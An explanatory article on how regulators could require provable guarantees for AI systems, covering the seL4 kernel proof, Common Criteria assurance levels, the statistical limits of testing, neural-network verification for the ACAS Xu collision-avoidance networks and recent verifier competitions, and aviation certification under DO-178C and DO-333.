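# Regulatory requirements for provable guarantees on AI systems and their effects on architecture and deployment

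## What a provable guarantee is and what a regulator could ask for

A provable guarantee on an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system has a stated safety property, as opposed to a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. Companies that build aircraft controls, medical devices or railway signals already have to show that their products are safe before the public uses them, mostly with test results and records of how they did the work. For a small class of software, they can provide a proof. Some researchers want regulators to require proofs, or something close to them, for AI systems whose failures could kill people. Whether this is sensible depends on what a proof covers and how much developers would have to change a system, or restrict its use, to get one.

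### Proofs about programs

Most current AI systems are learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from written rules. The usual example is a neural network. A training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the data well enough.

Proving anything about a program requires a specification, which states a property the system must have precisely enough to check mathematically. Suppose a company builds an insulin pump in which a learned model reads a patient's glucose level and picks a dose. A specification might be "For every glucose reading between 40 and 400, the model's output is at most 5 units an hour." "The pump is safe" is too vague to be one. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the system, as described, meets its specification in every case that the stated assumptions cover.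 A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It either proves the property, finds a counterexample (here, a reading in that range for which the model outputs more than 5 units an hour), or reports that it could do neither.

The pump's guarantee leaves a lot out. Five units may be far too much for this patient, or the sensor may have come loose, so that the model respects the limit while working from a false reading. The proof covers a mathematical description of the pump, not the physical pump attached to the patient. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archive page from the research group behind a well-known software proof, states that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim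 of dependability is useful only if it specifies what it covers.

The company can also get the pump's guarantee more easily by adding a few lines of ordinary code after the model that cut any dose above 5 units down to 5, and proving those lines correct. This code is a simple runtime monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during use and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is crossed. The guarantee then holds whatever the model does, without any proof about the model itself. A regulator might be satisfied with this, but the demand for proof has already changed the system's architecture by adding a component.

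### seL4, a proof that worked

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described their famous proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires and nothing else. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug there can undermine everything else on the machine.

The team worked with three descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract one describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The middle one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the last is the code itself, written in C. The team proved that each more detailed description allows only behavior that the one above it allows, so a wide class of properties proved about the short abstract version also holds for the code. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop,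 and the programs running on it cannot subvert it with malformed requests.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into work specific to seL4, and the team expected that proving a similar kernel correct would take about 6. Students using the kernel and programmers moving it to another processor had found 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and that proof exposed another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many of those could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

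To make proofs about the kernel possible, the team also kept interrupts mostly switched off while it runs, moved decisions about memory allocation to other programs, and left support for multiple processors for later. The kernel was still fast. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-tuned assembly code in a comparable kernel, though Klein and colleagues had not yet brought that fast route into the verified code. Changes were a bigger problem. One new feature touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof, 17% of the original effort, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

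seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware, which has to work as the model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave correctly, so keeping the guarantee in a system that has them requires verifying their drivers too. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. None of the guarantees hold if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

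These gaps matter in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since it finished the proof in 2009, but small defects have appeared in every unverified part, namely the hardware assumptions, the compiler assumptions and the start-up code. This record is strong evidence for the value of proof. The labour figures are the most dated part of the evidence because they come from people guiding a proof tool step by step. Proofs that take less labour would still rest on similar assumptions about the hardware, compiler and start-up code.

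### A public standard that requires formal methods

Regulators have some experience of asking for provable guarantees. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, sort evaluations into seven assurance levels. Each level sets how much evidence a product needs before approval, and the level is chosen according to how bad a failure would be. Under the Common Criteria (2022), an evaluator can assess a product at the lowest level without the developer's help. Level 4 is the highest that a company could probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line. Level 6 is the first to require formal methods, in the form of a mathematical model of selected security policies. To meet this requirement, the developer must formally demonstrate that the product's security functions satisfy the security objectives, written as formal properties, according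 to a guidance note from the French cybersecurity agency (ANSSI, 2022).

Level 7, the highest, adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with proofs that they correspond. According to seL4's comparison with the standard, an informal mapping from the design to the code is enough. So the strictest level of a well-established public standard does not require a proof about the code that runs.

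Levels 6 and 7 do constrain the architecture, because they require a "modular, layered and simple" design. Level 7 is practical, according to its own text, only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". The number of certified products is consistent with that limit. Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*, with certificates running into 2025, includes 1,786 products, of which 171 are at level 6 or slightly above and 5 are at level 7 or slightly above. Three of those five were certified through the French scheme. All 181 products certified in the United States are listed without a level.

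It is hard to tell from these counts whether the top level is too expensive or rarely needed. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, countries accept one another's certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 where the product follows a jointly developed security profile. A company that pays for level 7 therefore gets recognition abroad for a much lower level. This looks unlikely to change soon, because the final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps all seven levels and lists only updated terminology and corrected mistakes as its main changes.

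### Four things a rule can demand

A regulator who wants more than a developer's word has roughly four options. They run from lenient to strict, provided the property in question stays the same. (A proof that the insulin pump never exceeds 5 units asks less of a company than a tight numerical limit on patient deaths.)

A regulator could require a **documented process**, in which the developer follows listed steps, keeps records, and shows them to an inspector. The developer has to prove only that it followed the steps. Whoever wrote the rule has to show that the steps produce safe systems, and for software the evidence of that is usually weak. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a development method has met its reliability target in all n past projects, and the observer started with no opinion about the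 method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty successes in twenty projects give 21/22, which leaves about a 5% chance that the next product misses its target. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since new projects are rarely much like old ones.

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, backed by several kinds of evidence, which can include test results, process records and proofs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and reports its use for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case shifts the burden to the developer, who must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the case to conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer ran the best available tests,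 and to state the conditions under which the argument holds. The regulator must be able to spot a bad argument, which takes more expertise than checking that a form is complete.

**A numerical risk bound.** A quantitative guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of a stated harm, together with the reasons for believing it. The regulator has to choose the harm and the bound, and the developer has to show that the system stays below that bound. The best-known example is civil aviation's requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement they quote excludes software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software when everything else has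 to meet a number, but they also explained why nobody could show that software met it. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme takes another approach, which is to calculate such bounds from a mathematical model of the world.

A regulator could require the developer to supply **a formal proof** that the system meets a specification. The proof is easy to check. The prover used for seL4, for example, can export its proofs for a small, simple program to check independently, so the regulator need not trust the developer's mathematics. People still have to judge the specification and the assumptions. The regulator could write the specification itself, but it would then be responsible for any harm it left out. If the developer writes it instead, someone has to watch for properties chosen because they are easy to prove.

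A statute that required "formal verification" without defining it could be satisfied without any proofs. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for software in cars, recommends formal verification for its higher risk classes. But according to seL4's account of the standard, only the specification has to be formal, so ordinary testing against a formal specification counts.

### How far testing can go

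Why would a regulator want anything beyond testing? The main reason is a short calculation. Suppose each trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p after a clean run, find the value of p at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

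Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives this derivation of what statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) describes the approximation as very accurate for large n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulatory guidance already prescribes this method for assigning frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials. For example, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the bound on its frequency is one in 1,000.

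The rule works well enough for drugs, where a bound of one in 1,000 is useful. But a claim of at most one failure in a billion needs about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure on one test unit would take about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not make testing practical either. Extrapolating from one program's real debugging data, they found that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the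 program's target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Computers can run tests much faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli partly accepted this as a way around long test times. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Today a company with enough computing power could easily put a small learned model through three billion simulated trials, so the number of trials is not always the obstacle. But each trial also needs a way to judge whether the output was right, which might be a formula for an insulin dose or a panel of doctors for a medical diagnosis.

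The more serious problem is that the trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of what the system will meet in operation, and that nobody knew how to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. Three billion failure-free runs in a simulator therefore bound the failure rate only in the simulator. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately, because it assumes that inputs arrive by chance. For these reasons, approvals based on testing tend to come with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work and for which its evidence holds.

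Littlewood and Strigini also stated the limit without confidence levels. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000. To be confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have had other grounds, before the test, for believing in something like a million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level even though it recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

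Proof could be one of those other grounds. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought it might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. They added that no problem yet qualified, though seL4 arguably does now.

### Why learned models are harder

The seL4 team could break their proof into pieces because the kernel's code was divided into functions. For each function, they could write down what has to be true before it runs and what is true afterwards. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 properties that hold throughout the kernel's operation. When a proof failed, someone could find the missing check in the code and add it.

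No engineer set any one parameter of a neural network to meet a requirement, so requirements cannot be traced through the model line by line. The network's arithmetic is completely explicit, and in that sense the network is simpler than a kernel, but reading its parameters does not reveal the rule it follows in the way that reading C code does. Proving the training software correct would not help much either, because the proof would show that the software fits parameters to data as intended, while the model's behavior depends on the data.

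Writing the specification is often the hardest part. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write. Nobody can write the equivalent for a model that spots pedestrians in camera images, because there is no known formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, which is why people train a model for the job. Developers can still prove narrower properties, such as that the output stays within a limit or that tiny changes to an image will not change the answer. These properties can be valuable, but a car whose model satisfies both can still hit someone.

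Updates add to these difficulties. A small change to seL4 could require a person-year of new proof, and retraining a network can change every parameter at once, leaving little of the old proof to reuse. A regulator who relies on proof therefore has good reason to insist on a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change after approval. Algorithms that verify neural networks exist, and researchers had their early successes with small, frozen networks for keeping aircraft from colliding, a task engineers had already written down in another form.

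## Proving properties of a small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

All large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending midair collision and tells them how to avoid it. A newer family of these systems, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft. To design ACAS Xu, engineers described how aircraft move, how uncertain the sensors are, and how to weigh a collision against a needless alert. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, producing a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice.

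The table was too big, at over 2 gigabytes according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller, faster ones that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Memory is still a concern, since *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) puts the tables for horizontal manoeuvres alone at several gigabytes.

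Replacing the table with a network saved memory but made the system harder to check. A program can check every entry in a table, but a network also produces advice for all the points between those entries. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if none had failed, this would only show that fewer than about one in 500,000 encounters goes wrong. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out bad advice for every input in a region.

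### The networks and their properties

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs.

The output is five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The network has six hidden layers between its input and output, with 300 units in total. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step, max(0, z), is called a ReLU and is one of the most common functions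 used in neural networks.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both flying at 960 feet per second or more. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Stating this property requires only a range for each input and a comparison between outputs, so nobody had to define a safe flight. The team could also compare any suspicious output with the original table, an advantage most developers of learned models lack.

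### How a verifier finds a proof

Most of today's leading verifiers work roughly like this:

1. The verifier writes the input region as a range for each input and turns the property around into a forbidden output. For property 3, this is any set of scores in which "clear of conflict" is lowest.
2. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, from the bounds on the layer before. This is bound propagation.
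3. If the bounds on the outputs leave no room for the forbidden output, the property holds throughout the region. If the verifier tries an input and gets the forbidden output, it has a counterexample.
4. Otherwise it picks a ReLU unit whose sum could still be negative or positive and treats the two cases separately. In one case the unit outputs zero, and in the other it passes its sum on unchanged. The verifier then returns to step 2 for each case, with tighter bounds. This is branch-and-bound.

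A toy network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The property to prove is that the output is at most 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and adding these bounds gives [0, 2] for the output. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5.

The bound is too loose because it allows both hidden units to equal 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is at least 0, the hidden units are x and 0. If x is at most 0, they are 0 and −x. These cases cover every input, and the output lies in [0, 1] in both, so it never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the property had been "at most 0.5", x = 0.8 would have been a counterexample.

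Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A verifier can use bounds that are straight-line functions of the input instead of plain numbers. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. The two bounds add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property in one step. Much of the progress since 2017 comes from bounds of this kind, calculated on graphics processors.

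With n undecided units, there may be 2^n cases to check. If all 300 units of one ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases, far too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete, so probably no method can remove this problem altogether. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof builds logical operations out of ReLUs. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine such operations to encode any formula of a standard hard logic problem, and finding a counterexample then amounts to solving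 the formula.

The result is about the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier to verify. Splitting one unit often settles others, as in the toy example, where one split settled both units.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units. Unlike the steps above, Reluplex looks directly for a counterexample, treating the network as a list of linear equations plus the ReLU conditions. It starts with values that may break some of the conditions, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered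 more than three.

The ten real properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
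| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
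| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, at a cost of about ten days of computing for the checks that finished.

The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain it. But when 35 networks broke property 2, Katz and colleagues concluded that this behavior was acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. This conclusion may well be right, but it means the developers dropped a requirement after their system failed it. If a regulator required proof, someone other than the developer would probably have to decide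 whether a requirement could be dropped.

The team also checked, at five arbitrary points, whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. At one point, no change of up to 0.025 in each input altered it, but some change of up to 0.05 did. At another, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advice. Proving this took four hours, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Proving a guarantee for all inputs at once was feasible only on small networks.

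### Where verification stands in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the year before, when it solved 2,575 of about 2,700 instances (95%), according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks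 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

These percentages need some care. The main track grew from 16 sets of instances, or benchmarks, to 24, and some of the additions were hard, so a flat score probably hides some progress. On the other hand, almost a third of the 2026 instances come from a single benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner solved all of them. Without that benchmark its share falls to 91%. Individual benchmarks give a better picture:

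| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by the winner, 2025 | Solved by the winner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

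Differences of two or three instances mean little, because the organisers vary the instances in many benchmarks from year to year.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and the winner needed only about two seconds for many of them. This speed weakens the objection that retraining a network makes the old proof useless, because the developer can run the verifier again if a new proof takes only minutes of computing.

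The networks still fail properties that nobody trained them to satisfy. A benchmark introduced in 2026 tested 50 monotonicity properties on ACAS Xu networks. These properties compare two runs of the same network, for example to check that moving an input in one direction never moves an output the wrong way. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the properties in detail, so it is hard to tell whether the failures would matter in flight.

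Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder to verify. The ones in the competition have two or three layers and classify tiny pictures into ten classes with about 60% accuracy. The property to prove is that the answer stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255, a difference people can't see. The winner proved this for 62% of the instances within the 100-second limit. The benchmark leaves out pictures that a simple method can already handle, so the share for ordinary pictures would be higher.

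Another tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but there is good reason to doubt them. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, three of them on ACAS Xu. The transformer benchmark also leaves out nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out a proof. But some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over 10 million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Even if verifiers could handle models of that size, people would still need to specify a property of a conversation that is worth proving.

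Verifiers have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and Agate, an early prototype with a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, gave 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they include some instances for which they do. One benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another contains networks built from logic formulas with known solutions, using the same kind of gadgets as the NP-completeness proof.

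Two researchers at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. But a regulator would be relying on a large body of code that few people, if any, have read closely. The obvious remedy is to make verifiers output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as the prover behind seL4 does. Katz and colleagues already had this in mind in 2017, but it is still a long-term goal for the competition.

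### Rounding errors

A network's output is defined mathematically as an exact number, but a computer rounds at almost every step, and the result can depend on the chip and the order in which it adds numbers. A proof in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't strictly apply to the network running on the aircraft. The proof may also be wrong if the verifier rounds.

Reluplex had this second problem because it used ordinary rounded arithmetic instead of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results, so their 130 proofs were, strictly speaking, very strong evidence rather than proofs.

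The 2025 competition ran into the problem from the other side. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They ended up scoring everything twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of one millionth. For one tool this made a big difference. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came first on the CIFAR-100 classifiers under the strict rule, with 190 reported proofs. With the tiny tolerance it came last, because 19 of those proofs now counted as wrong. (On large networks NNV can also use a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so rounding may not be the whole explanation.)

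The organisers changed the rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but tools that reported a proof lose none, so two contradictory answers can both earn full points.

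This is a sensible compromise for a competition, but a regulator has to decide whether the system may fly. The natural solution is to prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error. In the toy example, the proof shows that the output is at most 1 when the limit is 1.5, so a rounding error of 0.0001 can't push it over the limit. For ACAS Xu, a developer could prove that "clear of conflict" always scores worse than some other advice by more than the largest possible rounding error on the aircraft's processor. The network then has to meet a slightly stricter requirement, and someone has to work out the error for that processor. Some verifiers also account for rounding in their own calculations. The developers of PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, state that it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

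### From the network to the aircraft

A larger gap lies between what the network outputs at one moment and what happens in the air. For example, the networks satisfy property 3, but two aircraft at the same height in the situation it covers might well collide anyway. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet away they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time.

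The advice, followed over time, must keep the aircraft apart. To prove that it does, a verifier has to consider the whole loop: the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, both aircraft move, the sensors take new readings, and another of the 45 networks may take over. Researchers call this closed-loop verification. Katz and colleagues did not do it for ACAS Xu. They cited earlier work that looked for regions in which the table version of an ACAS X system can't lead to a collision, and suggested combining that approach with Reluplex.

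Closed-loop proofs do exist for simpler systems, and two benchmarks in the 2026 competition involve them. The cersyve benchmark covers standard control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. A second neural network, the "safety certificate", marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state respects the safety limits, and that the system always moves from a marked state to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

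The other benchmark concerns a small drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier has to show that an energy-like quantity keeps falling, so that the drone settles down after a disturbance. Two tools solved all 80 instances. But to make the problem easier for verifiers, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proof covers only an approximation of the drone's motion.

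A closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu would need similar assumptions, and they would be harder to defend. It would have to assume limits on sensor errors, the delay before the aircraft responds, and above all the intruder's behavior. If the intruder may do anything, no advice can guarantee safety, because a fast enough aircraft can always chase down a slower one. Someone has to decide which intruder behavior to rule out, and the guarantee holds only in airspace where no other aircraft behaves that way. These assumptions belong in the operational design domain, together with the ranges of speed and distance that the proof covers.

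### Designs that make proof easier

A developer who needs a proof has good reason to use small networks with few inputs and simple activation functions such as ReLU. With five inputs, a verifier can also divide the input region into small boxes, which is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. The ACAS Xu engineers split their network into 45 networks to make it faster, which also removed two inputs from each one and kept each small enough to verify.

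Researchers who want to verify larger models often start by simplifying them. For the transformer benchmark, the designers cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. Another benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers added a second network that generates those images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs to search, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they may well not cover a puddle or a parked truck.

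Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. During training, they calculate bounds much like a verifier's and adjust the parameters to keep the bounds tight, which lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With training against changes of 2/255 in each colour value, a network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. The winning verifier could prove for 66.0% that the answer was right and that no such change would alter it. With training against changes of 8/255, the same architecture classified 57.2% correctly, a drop of 26 percentage points, with proofs for 35.5%. There is no figure for the same architecture with ordinary training, but other classifiers passed 95% on these pictures years ago.

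A wider version of the first network classified more pictures correctly, 85.4%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures, compared with 7% for the narrower network. If the networks were robust on all the unfinished cases, the wider one would be robust on about 75% of pictures and the narrower one on about 73%. So the wider network may be more accurate and more robust, but a rule that counts only finished proofs would favor the narrower one.

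Two networks that behave identically can differ a lot in how hard they are to prove safe. Researchers at George Mason University wrote a program, ReluSplitter, that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by adding units whose sign the verifier can't determine in advance. A developer who plans for verification from the start therefore has an advantage over one who tries to add it later.

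The developer can also drop the neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* proposes to shrink the tables into branching diagrams of yes-or-no tests, which can in principle reproduce a table exactly. If the diagram matches the table everywhere, anything engineers have proved about the table also holds for the diagram. A strict enough proof requirement could easily push developers towards this kind of solution, and for ACAS Xu that might be a good outcome. But the approach works only because the table already existed, and a developer whose model recognises pedestrians has no such table.

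## How aviation regulators approve learned models

A manufacturer that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft has to convince an aviation authority, usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the equipment is safe. Proving properties of the network, as researchers did for ACAS Xu, isn't enough. Both agencies have begun to work out how to approve learned models, but neither has made formal proof a general requirement. They rely on tests, records of how the developer trained the model, and strict limits on what the model may do.

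### The rules for ordinary software

Both authorities accept DO-178C, an international standard for aircraft software that appears in Europe as ED-12C. Each piece of software gets an assurance level that depends on what could happen if it failed. The highest level is for software with a potentially catastrophic impact, as AIA, the trade association of the US aerospace industry, explains. The levels run from A down to D. (There is also a level E, for software with no effect on safety, which carries no requirements.)

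| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate for the whole system, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show that rate | Code that the tests must run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Every statement and branch, with each condition shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Every statement and branch |
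| C | Major: much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | No requirement |

The rates come from EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes and apply to a whole aircraft system, because DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. The hours, calculated with the rule of three, suggest that a developer could support a level D claim by testing alone but could not test for long enough to support a level A claim.

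The developer therefore needs other evidence, and most of it comes from tracing. Engineers refine system requirements into software requirements, and then into requirements detailed enough to turn directly into code. For levels A to C, they must be able to trace the code back to these requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes such documentation and verification as the foundation of aviation software certification. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches may do something the requirements don't call for.

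DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs in place of certain reviews and tests. They have to show that their method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and they have to justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's own processor, because a proof covers only a description of that processor. DO-333 makes proof optional at every level, so it is more lenient than the top two levels of the Common Criteria.

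If a developer verifies code with proofs rather than tests, there is no test coverage to measure. The developer must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond what they specify.

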